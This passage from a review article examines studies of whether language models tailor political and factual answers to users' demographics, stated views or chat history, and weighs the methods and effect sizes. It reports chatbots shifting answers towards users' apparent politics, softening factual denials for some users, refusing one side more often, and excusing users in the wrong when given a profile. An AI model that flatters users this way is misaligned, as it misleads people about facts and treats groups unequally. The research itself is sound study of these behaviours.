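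The calculation leaves out any effect the words have on their own. Tonneau and colleagues found such an effect in OLMo 2, an open model. It never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of the other two models. A difference in answers therefore does not prove that a model has inferred anything about the user.

### Real conversations before political questions

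Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, ran the most direct test of whether real conversations change political answers. They used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The participants had also reported their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics. The researchers placed each conversation before each test question, as though the same user had continued with a new request. They then measured the probability that two models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, assigned to "Yes" and to "No".

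The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. The 132 political questions included whether bans on assault weapons significantly reduce mass shootings and whether school vouchers improve student performance. The researchers labelled each answer as fitting a liberal or a conservative worldview in the United States. They checked whether different groups received the same answer, not whether the answers were accurate. Identity-swap tests make a similar comparison, but here the whole conversation changed along with the identity.

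They reported two scores, which are easy to confuse:

- *Sensitivity* is the percentage of questions on which the model's answers to a group differ significantly from its answers to a reference group, in either direction.
- *Bias* measures whether the answers to a group lean the same way across all the questions.

Suppose a model gives women slightly more liberal answers than men on 50 of 100 questions and slightly more conservative ones on the other 50. If all the differences are statistically significant, sensitivity is 100%, but bias is about zero because the differences cancel out. High sensitivity alone is therefore not evidence of opinion tailoring, which requires answers to move towards what the group supposedly wants to hear. Neither score measures the size of a change. A sensitivity of 50% means that half the questions showed a detectable difference, which may be too small to turn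 a yes into a no.

Both models were sensitive to gender and ethnicity in all five subjects, and Qwen3 was much more sensitive than Llama 3 on the political questions. Judging by the bias scores, both models gave more liberal answers to women and non-binary users than to men, and to Hispanic users than to White users. They gave more conservative answers to Black users than to White users, and to older users than to younger ones. The two models tended to lean the same way for the same groups, with a correlation of 0.81 on the political questions.

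The age pattern is what we would expect if the models were stereotyping older people as conservative. Stereotyping would explain the result for Black users less well, since Black Americans vote heavily for Democrats. But nearly all the Black participants in PRISM came from Africa, so the result may reflect their region, or what people there chose to discuss, more than their race.

The size of the differences does not support Kearney and colleagues' conclusion that such biases create "different political factual realities" for different people. On the political questions, the coefficients they plot for gender and ethnicity are around 0.1 or less in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of a liberal answer. If a model gives the liberal answer half the time, a change of 0.1 raises that to about 52.5%. For age, they give the direction of the difference but not its size.

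Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the test to measure how big the differences were. They used three other open models, 50 questions from each subject and a second set of conversations alongside PRISM. They also recorded the answer each model gave instead of the probabilities behind it. On the political questions, groups differed significantly in 31 of 48 comparisons.

 

The differences were tiny. For Llama and Qwen with PRISM conversations, the average gap between the two most different groups was 0.72 percentage points on political questions, or about a third of one question out of 50. Instructing the models to be fair and avoid bias reduced the gap to 0.60 points.

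These results are compatible with those of Kearney and colleagues. A study with thousands of conversations can reliably detect a very small difference, and statistical significance shows only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence supports the view that demographic group has a real but small average effect on political answers.

### Different cues, different conclusions

Concern about dialect began with how models judge speakers. As Kearney and colleagues recount, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed models tweets by a criminal defendant and found that the models recommended harsher sentences when the tweets were in African American English rather than standard English. This is strong evidence that dialect can affect a model's decisions, but the dialect was the defendant's, not the user's. A model could judge a speaker harshly and still give that speaker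 the same opinion on taxes as anyone else.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion about a model. Seven models received a user's name, an explicit statement of the user's identity or an earlier conversation. Names and statements appeared either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and the conversations came from either real people or a language model, making six cues. The tasks included 100 of the political questions from Kearney and colleagues and 166 requests to write about political issues.

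On the political questions, only explicit statements produced significant differences. The table shows four of the six cues. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in the share of liberal answers, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

| Cue | Black minus White | Non-binary minus male | Aged 55+ minus 18–34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the user's message | +2.8* | +4.2* | +0.4 |
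| Statement in the system prompt | +0.9 | +3.8* | +0.4 |
| Real earlier conversation | -0.4 | +0.7 | -0.2 |
| Name in the user's message (unisex names for non-binary) | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The writing requests gave a similar result. Only explicit statements of race or gender made a significant difference, and the largest difference was about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Age had no significant effect on either political task with any cue.

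An auditor who used explicit statements of race would conclude that these models give Black users more liberal answers than White users. Kearney and colleagues, who used real conversations, found the opposite. Weeber and colleagues also used real conversations and found a difference in the same direction as Kearney's, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. They used only five conversations for each group, so they could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger studies, and their results neither confirm nor refute the age pattern.

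The reversal was clearer on a moral task. Weeber and colleagues gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the user's message stated a race, the models agreed with the forum's verdict 4.0 percentage points more often for White users than for Black users. When the models were instead given real earlier conversations, they agreed 1.2 points less often for White users than for Black users. Both differences were significant.

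Tonneau and colleagues found the same instability in advice about health, salaries and the law, but they did not test political questions. They used 14.8 million prompts and four cues: names, dialect, dialogue history and explicit labels. They formatted each name as an entry in a chatbot's memory, and for dialect they rewrote the question itself, changing "I have had" to "I done had", for example. For each of three models and three subjects, they checked whether the cues agreed about which group received the better outcome. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results for race, and the same was true for gender. A study that relied on one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

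The choice of cue matters so much partly because cues differ in how strongly they indicate a group, as the figures for inferred race show. Cues also change other features of the text. A dialect alters grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation adds a lot of text on another subject. Tonneau and colleagues found that reading difficulty, which varied considerably between cues, helped to predict the answers in every model and subject. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement such as "I am a 60-year-old woman" as a request to take age and gender into account, since people seldom mention such things without a reason. If so, experiments with explicit statements overestimate how much a model would adapt to the same woman if she had said nothing about herself.

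### Topic or style?

The results from PRISM are hard to interpret because earlier conversations differ in topic as well as style. More than half of PRISM's conversations came from participants whom the organisers had asked to discuss their values or something controversial. Someone who has just argued about abortion may have stated an opinion that bears directly on the next question. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but not its topic, and they acknowledge that some users may have stated their identity outright. Their title attributes the changes to "the way you talk", but their experiment cannot separate the effects of style and topic.

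Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used statistical models to predict each answer from the user's demographics and from features of the conversation, including its topic, emotions, politeness and reading difficulty. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Conversations about racism, the LGBTQ+ community or the plot of *1984* led to more liberal political answers, while conversations about pets or immigration policy led to more conservative ones. Some of these links are easy to explain as a response to the user's apparent politics, but the link with pets is harder to explain that way.

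They also compared pairs of users. When both users had discussed the same topic, Gemma's salary recommendations differed by an average of $1,483 if the users were from the same demographic group and $1,508 if they were from different groups. When the topics differed, the averages rose to $1,677 and $1,681. Changing the topic therefore affected the recommendations much more than changing the group. Answers to political questions also differed more between users who had discussed different topics.

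Topic can still produce differences between groups, because groups talk about different things. In PRISM, women and non-binary users discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did, which might help to explain why they received more liberal answers. But they also discussed pets more often, which would make the answers less liberal. Controlling for topic reduced the influence of demographics by only about 15%. Users get much the same result whether a model responds to their group or to a topic the group favours, but the difference matters to developers because preventing a model from inferring demographics would not stop it from responding to topics.

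Answers also varied widely between individual conversations, even though the averages were small. Outside the salary questions, the share of a given answer could differ by up to 50 percentage points between conversations. An earlier chat can therefore change a model's answers considerably, even though the user's demographic group usually predicts little of the change.

Political leaning is the characteristic most relevant to opinion tailoring, but it was among those that made the least difference across all the subjects Neplenbroek and colleagues tested. In about three-quarters of the conversations in the dataset, the organisers chose the opening prompt, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry, so a model would have had little chance to infer the user's politics from many of them.

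## Does tailoring appear in realistic conversations?

Someone who argues with a chatbot about immigration for ten messages makes their politics fairly clear, even without naming a party. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) simulated such users in *AI Pandering*. They had a DeepSeek model play one of five characters, ranging from an anti-establishment progressive to a populist right-wing activist, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The character discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o or with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and argued for its views without ever naming its ideology. They ran each of the 15 combinations of character and tone 100 times.

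The chatbots recommended different news outlets to different characters. AllSides, a company that rates media bias, sorts outlets into five categories from left to right. Of Grok's recommendations for outlets in the left category, 60% went to the progressive and 3% to the populist. In the right category, 2% went to the progressive and 52% to the populist. Book recommendations followed a similar pattern, with 98% of Grok's recommendations of Naomi Klein going to the progressive. These recommendations are weaker evidence of opinion tailoring than a changed answer to a factual question, because a reader's taste is a reasonable basis for suggesting a book.

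Bisbee and colleagues therefore also asked factual questions at the end of the conversation, using the same words for every character. Some questions called for a number from 0 to 100, such as how confident we can be that the 2020 elections were secure. Both chatbots gave different numbers depending on the character's politics, and ChatGPT's number for the election question differed even between the populist and a mainstream conservative. The pattern was much less consistent for open-ended questions.

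| Open-ended question | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in 2020? (share of explicit denials) | Over 85% for liberals and centrists, 60–70% for the populist | About 75% for liberals, 65% for the populist |
| Do vaccines do more harm than good? (share answering "no") | Almost 100% for everyone | Over 90% for most, 85–90% for the populist in two tones |
| What is the main cause of global warming? (share mentioning natural causes) | Generally under 10%, with no political pattern | Under 20%, slightly higher for conservatives |

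The softer answers about illegal voting typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" and then said that investigations had found no evidence. The populist usually received a denial too, so the answers differed in emphasis rather than contradicting each other. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that a chatbot adapts more when a question leaves room for hedging. The subject of the earlier conversation may also matter. The conservative characters had complained that people dismiss concerns about non-citizen voting, while none of the characters had instructions to discuss the climate. But all of them had discussed vaccines, and the answers about vaccines barely changed, so the earlier subject can't be the whole explanation.

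The chatbots also encouraged users to act on their views, and did so more often when the user was extreme or confrontational. Between 66% and 99% of conversations contained at least implicit encouragement, depending on the character and tone. The overall rate is poor evidence of tailoring because even the lowest figure is high, so the differences between characters matter more.

### Who decides that the chatbot agrees?

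*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. However, the simulated user, a DeepSeek model, decided when this had happened. It was instructed to end the conversation with one codeword if it had convinced the chatbot, and with another if it judged that it never would. It might reasonably take "you raise a valid concern" as a sign that it had succeeded, while a human reader might call it politeness. It also kept arguing until it reached a verdict, which gave the chatbot repeated opportunities to concede something.

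A second problem is that the characters' positions were often compatible. The mainstream conservative believed that elections should be secure, transparent and trusted by both parties. The mainstream liberal believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot could say the same thing to everyone and agree with both. The agreement rate doesn't compare answers to the same question, so a high rate for every character doesn't establish that the chatbot tailored its opinions.

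Bisbee and colleagues ran two checks, but neither fully solves these problems. First, they found that the chatbot's replies were more similar in meaning to the user's messages than in random pairings of messages and replies on the same topic. But a rebuttal can also be similar to the message it rebuts, and the similarity grew by only 0.0016 per turn, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Second, they had GPT-4o check whether the simulated users had abandoned their own positions, and it found that they rarely had. This makes it unlikely that the users moved towards the chatbot, but does not confirm that the chatbot moved towards them.

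Models may also agree more with simulated users than with real ones. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) compared generated users with users reconstructed from Debate.org messages, and models were considerably more reluctant to adopt the arguments of the reconstructed users. Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound because their characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do.

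*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) avoided the stopping problem by giving every user a fixed script. In one version, the user described a view on abortion over several messages, then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer whatever the reply. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. These averaged 4.8 for users who strongly opposed abortion and 8.4 for users who strongly supported abortion rights. The other five systems mostly declined to take a position.

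A system could decline the final question and still have tailored its earlier replies. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but it had already adapted its replies while the user was describing their view over four messages. In an exploratory analysis, its replies to the fourth message averaged 2.9 for strong opponents of abortion and 6.9 for strong supporters of abortion rights, a gap that had grown with each message. Scoring only the final answer would have missed most of this tailoring, which is a good reason to study whole conversations.

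The scripted users stated an opinion on abortion itself, so these results don't show that the systems extrapolated from the user's identity. Timoneda tested for extrapolation by having the same users ask about access to guns, which they had not mentioned. Only Grok's answers followed the user's politics. All six systems could place users on a left-right scale when asked, so the others apparently had the necessary information but did not use it to choose a position on guns.

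This distinction may also help explain why Grok's answers on climate change moved in one experiment and barely moved in the other. Timoneda's users had argued about the climate, and Grok 4.3's answers averaged 6.8 out of 10 for strong sceptics and 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing, with 10 representing the scientific consensus. Bisbee and colleagues did not include climate among their assigned subjects. But the two experiments took place about half a year apart, so a change in Grok could be responsible.

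### Unscripted conversations

Bisbee and colleagues looked for similar behavior in WildChat, a public collection that includes about 838,000 English-language conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They found only 39 users who described themselves as liberal and 3 who described themselves as conservative, too few to compare.

They looked at vocabulary instead, compiling 60 pairs of terms that American liberals and conservatives use for the same thing, such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". They scored the user's side and ChatGPT's side of each political conversation separately, from -1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). They excluded conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective.

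Across 7,674 conversations, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.32 for each one-point rise in the user's score. Replies to a user who used only conservative terms would therefore score about 0.64 higher than replies to a user who used only liberal terms. Controlling for topic, country and model version barely changed the estimate.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT adopts partisan wording in real use, but weaker evidence that it changes its opinions. ChatGPT can repeat the phrase "illegal immigrants" and still argue for letting them stay. The users also asked different questions, whereas users in an identity-swap test all ask the same one.

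Many people with several conversations in the collection used conservative terms in one and liberal terms in another. When Bisbee and colleagues compared conversations by the same person, the estimate rose to 0.42. A person's identity is largely constant between chats, so it can't account for this result. ChatGPT was probably responding to the words in each conversation rather than to a stable inference about the user's identity. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

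### Asking the users themselves

Real people wrote the messages in WildChat, but nobody asked them what they thought of the replies. Batzner and colleagues consider this a general weakness of research on sycophancy. Although "sycophancy" implies seeking approval, none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. Only one used human raters, who judged the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend terms such as "response alignment" when researchers have not measured human perception.

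The objection is stronger against claims that a model's answers flatter or please people than against claims about opinion tailoring, because an answer can change in substance whether or not the user notices. The user's judgement is still valuable, especially when the alternative is another language model's guess about which answer fits a conservative. Timoneda had a human coder check 700 of the language models' classifications, which makes the scores more trustworthy, but the coder was not the person receiving the advice.

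The experiment by Jain and colleagues answers the objection most directly. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary queries, sending an average of 90 each on subjects such as coursework, health and travel. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain a possible government policy on each of ten issues, including abortion, taxes and immigration. For each issue, the same model wrote one explanation with the student's full chat history and one without it. Students saw the two in random order and rated how closely each matched their own political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

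With the history, average ratings rose by 0.18 points for Claude and fell by 0.04 for GPT, but both changes could easily be due to chance. Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs, though some of these differences would occur with any two generated answers.

The average could hide tailoring if the models had learned some students' politics and not others', since a history full of programming questions gives a model little basis for tailoring an explanation of tax policy. Jain and colleagues therefore asked each model to guess the student's political views and had the student rate the guess. Students called the guess at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT and 45% for Claude. Ratings ran from -2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 when the model declined to guess. Each additional point was associated with an explanation 0.12 points closer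 to the student's views for GPT and 0.20 points closer for Claude. A very accurate guess therefore corresponded to an explanation about 0.24 points closer for GPT and 0.40 for Claude than when the model made no guess.

We would expect this result if a model must infer a user's politics before it can tailor an explanation to them, but it does not prove that the inference caused the closer match. The analysis compared different students and did not adjust for how each one rated the explanations written without their history. Some students may rate everything generously, including the guess and the explanation. Others may have views close to the model's usual output, which would make their politics easier to guess and its explanations more agreeable to them even without tailoring. The researchers controlled for whether students were liberal, which reduces the second problem but probably doesn't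 remove it.

Even this experiment answers only part of the objection, because the students judged whether an explanation resembled their views, not whether it was flattering or matched those views too closely.

### When the product remembers

Many chatbots carry information from one conversation to the next by storing a short profile of the user instead of the full history. Jain and colleagues created such profiles from the students' chats and tested how they affected personal advice. They used ten situations from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model's reply didn't suggest that the person was at fault. Adding a profile raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the full history instead raised it by only 12 and 2 points. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with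 either.

A profile may have a stronger effect because it concentrates the personal details. But the prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, which could explain the effect instead. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 15 points when the researchers added unrelated conversations containing nothing about the user, so a rise in agreement is not always a response to the person. The researchers did not test profiles on political explanations.

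*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* tested the effect of saved political views in the ordinary version of ChatGPT. Karadal and Kekulluoglu gave it opinions on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes typical of Republican or Democratic voters. They entered these opinions either as custom instructions, which users write themselves, or through the memory feature, which selects details from conversations. They then started new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The words "economy" and "local" appeared more often in answers for the Republican-leaning user, and "democracy" and "global" in answers for the Democratic-leaning user. Custom instructions and memory had similar effects.

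The experiment also shows that users may have little control over what a chatbot remembers. ChatGPT saved nothing when the opinions were simply repeated, even up to ten times. It saved a view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion, along with a paragraph about the user's reasons and ideas for education. It then immediately saved a single sentence supporting diversity programmes. Someone who mentions a political opinion therefore can't easily predict whether it will affect later chats.

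These results are unusually relevant because they concern a real product. But with only eight questions and one memory account for each political side, a small effect of memory is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between answers. Answers that differ in emphasis may also reach the same conclusion.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected over 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. Some versions of each question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". These statements changed every model's answers to some degree. Among the models they analysed first, Gemini models were the most sensitive,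 followed by Claude and then GPT. The answers changed most on questions about the candidates, campaign events and the significance of the election.

The test was unrealistic despite the number of responses. Cen and colleagues did not expect people to introduce themselves this way, and they used programming interfaces instead of public chatbots because the chatbots limited the number of messages and had personalisation that was difficult to switch off. A clean test on them would have required new accounts every day. The researchers also measured how much two answers differed in meaning, but not whether either had moved towards the user's politics. A model that only added a sentence about Hispanic voters would have counted as sensitive.

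## Do models accommodate left and right equally?

A model can move towards every user's politics and still treat the two sides differently. Equal treatment could mean any of three things:

- *Equal movement*: answers shift as far from the baseline for left-wing users as for right-wing users.
- *Equal distance from the centre*: after the shift, answers to both groups are equally partisan.
- *Equal willingness to answer*: both groups receive an answer equally often.

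A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, described earlier, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 out of 10 for strong supporters of abortion rights and 4.8 for strong opponents. Its baseline was 6.8, so it moved nearly as far for supporters (about 1.6 points) as for opponents (2.0). But its answers to supporters were 3.4 points above the midpoint of the scale, while its answers to opponents were almost exactly at the midpoint. An opponent could fairly complain that the model agreed with supporters but only compromised with opponents.

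### One cue moves the answers much further

Törnberg and Schimmel ran the most detailed test of whether models accommodate left and right equally in April 2026, using three sets of questions. The first was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements. The second was 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz. The third was 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a series of surveys that records how Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans answered. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

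They first asked every question without describing the person asking. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 panel questions on which the parties differed most, with and without a one-sentence introduction. This produced 30,990 responses in total. For the panel questions, they used the Wasserstein distance to measure how close each answer was to each party's answers. This distance is how far responses would have to move along the ordered options to turn one set of answers into the other.

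All six models leaned left on all three instruments when the prompt didn't identify the user. They scored between -1.23 and -0.42 on the Political Compass, where -2 is the far left and +2 the far right, and between -0.70 and -0.18 on the typology quiz, which runs from -1 to +1. Their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57–63% of all panel questions. A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the Political Compass scores. The test has 36 right-wing statements and only 20 left-wing ones, so a model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right.

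The table shows what the introductions did to the 500 most partisan panel questions.

| Introduction | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats (range across models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 percentage points of no introduction |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction moved all six models past the 50% line, and five of them past the midpoint of the Political Compass. GPT-5 went from about -1.07 to +0.47 on that test, and only GPT-4o stayed on the left, at -0.50. The researcher introduction, used as a control, had a small effect, which shows that the models were not simply reacting to any introduction. Two further introductions presented the user as a researcher at a progressive or a conservative think tank and produced the same lopsided pattern with smaller shifts.

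The answers moved an average of 0.081 towards Republicans for the conservative user and 0.010 towards Democrats for the progressive user, measured by Wasserstein distance. Törnberg and Schimmel describe the rightward movement as 8.0 times as large. All six models moved further right than left, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if a larger move in either direction were equally likely.

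### The size of the asymmetry depends on the scale

The direction of this result is much more reliable than the ratio of eight to one. The ratio divides by a number close to zero, so small changes in the leftward shift alter it a lot. When Törnberg and Schimmel used the distance from Democrats' answers for both cues, the ratio rose to about 13. They ran the main conditions three more times, and the leftward shift averaged 0.000 across all four runs, so no ratio can be calculated. The difference between the two shifts is a better summary because it barely changed, from 0.159 to 0.150.

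Wasserstein distance can also miss movement to the left. Suppose 60% of Democrats somewhat favour a policy and 40% strongly favour it. The answer "somewhat favour" is then 0.4 steps from the Democrats' answers, and "strongly favour" is 0.6 steps away. A model that switches from "somewhat" to "strongly" for a progressive user has moved left, but its measured distance from Democrats has increased. Since progressives are to the left of the average Democrat, this could plausibly have happened on some questions.

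Counting the questions on which a model is closer to Democrats avoids that problem but creates a ceiling, because the share can't exceed 100%. For example, at the midpoints of the ranges in the table, which are not the models' actual averages, the share starts at 73.5%, rises to 89% for the progressive and falls to 28.5% for the conservative.

| Way of measuring the shift | Progressive | Conservative | Ratio |
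|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +15.5 | -45 | 2.9 |
| Log odds | +1.07 | -1.94 | 1.8 |
| Proportion of the available room | 58% | 61% | 1.05 |

The log odds of a share p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 1.02 at the start, 2.09 for the progressive and -0.92 for the conservative. This scale gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where there is less room to move. The last row also accounts for the room to move. For the progressive, answers could move towards Democrats on only 26.5% of the questions, and the share rose by 15.5 points. For the conservative, answers could move the other way on 73.5%, and the share fell by 45 points.

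The best scale depends on the question. Percentage points are best for measuring how many answers a user's politics would change, and on that scale conservatives clearly see more change. Log odds are more useful for comparing how strongly the two cues influence the models. But much of the asymmetry comes from where the models started, since it shrinks from 8 to 1.8, and almost disappears on one reasonable scale.

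In the same illustration, the models moved much further for the conservative but gave the progressive more partisan answers, measured by distance from the centre. If the centre is 50%, the answers to the progressive are 39 points from it and those to the conservative are 21.5 points from it.

### Do models assume a left-leaning auditor?

Törnberg and Schimmel propose that models treat an unidentified person asking survey questions as a left-leaning auditor. If so, the baseline already includes some accommodation, and learning that the user is a progressive Democrat changes little. A simpler alternative is that the models have a stable left lean and also accommodate users. Such a model would give its usual left-leaning answers to an unidentified user and change them slightly for a progressive and a lot for a conservative. Both explanations predict the main results, and both predict that the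 researcher introduction would have little effect, so this control can't distinguish between them.

The main evidence that the models infer an auditor comes from asking them which answer the person wanted. For an unidentified user, they chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time and the Republican-leaning option 11% of the time. When the user was a conservative Republican, they chose the Democratic-leaning option 19% of the time. In a separate test, the models cited the multiple-choice format as a clue to who was asking in 91% of their descriptions of the unidentified user.

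But a model with a left lean might also select the left-leaning option because it considers that option sensible and so assumes a reasonable person would want it. The models' descriptions of the user give some support to this explanation. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed the unidentified user at 3.9 on average, almost at the midpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel note that public debate often portrays academics as left-leaning, but the models did not rate this academic as noticeably liberal.

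A better test is to replace the supposed academic with somebody else. Törnberg and Schimmel did this on the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the user as an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree who got a survey in the mail, or a student doing civics homework. If assuming an academic user caused most of the left lean, the retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers. On average, answers shifted 0.035 to the right for the ordinary American, 0.032 to the right for the retiree and 0.008 to the left for the student. Introducing the user as a conservative Republican shifted answers to the same questions by 0.469, more than 13 times as much as any of these.

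Individual models differed from the average. GPT-5 moved 0.143 to the right for the ordinary American, about 22% as far as it moved for the conservative, while DeepSeek-R1 moved slightly left for all three. Inferring that the user is an auditor may therefore explain a meaningful part of GPT-5's lean but little of the lean in most of the other models. The test isn't conclusive because two of the introductions still mentioned a survey, which could have suggested that a researcher was involved. Timoneda's baseline for GPT-5.5 avoids this problem because the user asked only "So should abortion be legal?" with no multiple-choice options. The answers still leaned liberal, though this was one model on one issue.

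Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the further left a model's baseline was, the further right it moved for the conservative (a correlation of +0.80) and the less it moved left for the progressive (-0.79). They argue that models with a strong ideological commitment should have resisted the conservative cue more. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that training made models resist conservatives, but not to the idea that models have a stable lean and also accommodate users. They also acknowledge that a ceiling would produce both correlations.

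The correlations are also partly built into the arithmetic:

rightward shift = left lean at baseline − left lean after the conservative cue

The shift is measured from the baseline, so a model with a high baseline tends to show a large shift whatever the cause. If models' leans before and after the cue were unrelated and varied equally between models, this calculation alone would produce a correlation of about +0.71. For the progressive cue, the same reasoning gives about -0.71, close to the observed -0.79. The models varied much more after the conservative cue than before it, which reduces the built-in correlation, so the calculation alone probably doesn't explain the observed +0.80. But with only six models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the +0.80 runs from about zero to 0.98.

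A third possibility is that models read an introduction such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican, rather than as a description of the user. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly has some effect. It would produce the same asymmetry, because a model whose usual answers already resemble those of Democrats would change them little when it answers as a Democrat.

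On balance, a left-leaning default combined with accommodation explains the results more simply. Some of the default may be accommodation, but the tests with ordinary users suggest this part is small in most of these models.

### Results from other audits

Other experiments give mixed results on which side models accommodate more. Most models in the Brazilian study moved further for right-wing users. In Batzner and colleagues' German test, scores rose most for a politician from the right-wing AfD, the party with the lowest starting score. Both results fit the idea that answers move furthest where they have the most room to move.

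Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the opposite. In six of their eight models, describing the user as liberal moved the answers further than describing the user as conservative. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers moved 0.46 points for liberals and 0.16 for conservatives, and Mistral Large's moved 0.71 and 0.26. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Scout moved further for conservatives, by about a tenth of a point each. Loaded wording in the question had a similarly uneven effect, moving answers by an average of 0.74 points in the direction liberal users generally favoured and 0.23 in the other.

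This may be because the baseline was different. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured the shifts for liberals and conservatives from the answers given to a user who claimed to be ideologically neutral, not from those given to an unidentified user. If models assume that an unidentified user leans left, calling the user neutral would remove that assumption, and calling the user liberal would then shift the answers more. The reversal would then support the inferred-auditor hypothesis. But the study also used different models and did not restrict itself to the questions that divide the parties most, so the models' answers may have had more room to move left. Comparing answers to unidentified and self-described neutral users on the same questions would help to settle this.

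The asymmetry also depends on how the prompt describes the user. When Fu and colleagues used detailed profiles, the two most responsive models moved up to 9.0 points right and 7.0 points left, a ratio far below eight to one. Six of their thirteen models also moved less for the most extreme right-wing group than for a milder one, so a single conservative label can't represent the whole right.

Grok's results show why researchers should measure a model's starting point separately from its accommodation. Bisbee and colleagues found that Grok recommended conservative news sources, particularly Fox News, to a wider range of simulated users than ChatGPT did. In conversation, however, Grok was if anything less likely than ChatGPT to agree with conservatives' positions, according to the simulated users themselves.

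Timoneda found a different pattern in Grok 4.3. It usually declined to take a position on abortion, but when it took one, its answers averaged 0.1 out of 10 for strong opponents and 4.1 for strong supporters. It therefore agreed with opponents, while its answers to supporters were slightly on the opponents' side of the midpoint. The older Grok 3 had accommodated supporters too, so a new release can change which side a model accommodates.

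Models also differ widely in how much they accommodate anyone. *Pander Score* (2026) measured how much a model's expressed belief in a claim rises with the user's apparent belief. Among flagship models in August 2026, the conversational score was 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, indistinguishable from zero. The scores don't compare left with right, but differences this large make six models from April 2026 a weak basis for a general claim about how unequally chatbots treat the two sides.

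### Who gets an answer?

A model can also favour one side by declining to answer the other. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 with simulated users who stated their politics and then made political requests, such as for a defence of gun control or an argument denying climate change. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Request | Conservative user | Liberal user |
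|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal-leaning | 68% | 40% |

With equal numbers of each type of request, the model would refuse conservatives 56% of the time and liberals 58%. An auditor who compared only these overall rates would see almost no difference and miss that the model was much more willing to argue for the user's own side.

More recent models do refuse one side more often than the other, but not always the same side. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, Llama 4 Scout initially refused 13.5% of prompts from conservatives and 3.1% of those from liberals. Claude Haiku 5.5 also refused conservatives more often. Timoneda found the reverse in Claude Opus 4.8, which took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strong opponents of abortion and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The two studies define refusal differently. Timoneda counts a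 balanced overview without a conclusion as a refusal, whereas Macmillan-Scott and colleagues required a rating on a five-point scale.

Opus gave strong opponents of abortion more direct answers than it gave other users, but those answers did not always agree with their views. It gave some of them a liberal answer and others a conservative one, and its answers were moderate on average. On Catalan independence, Opus declined to take a position in 96% of its answers, with no difference between the two sides, so the same model can be equally willing to answer both sides on one issue but not on another.

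### What "models lean left" means

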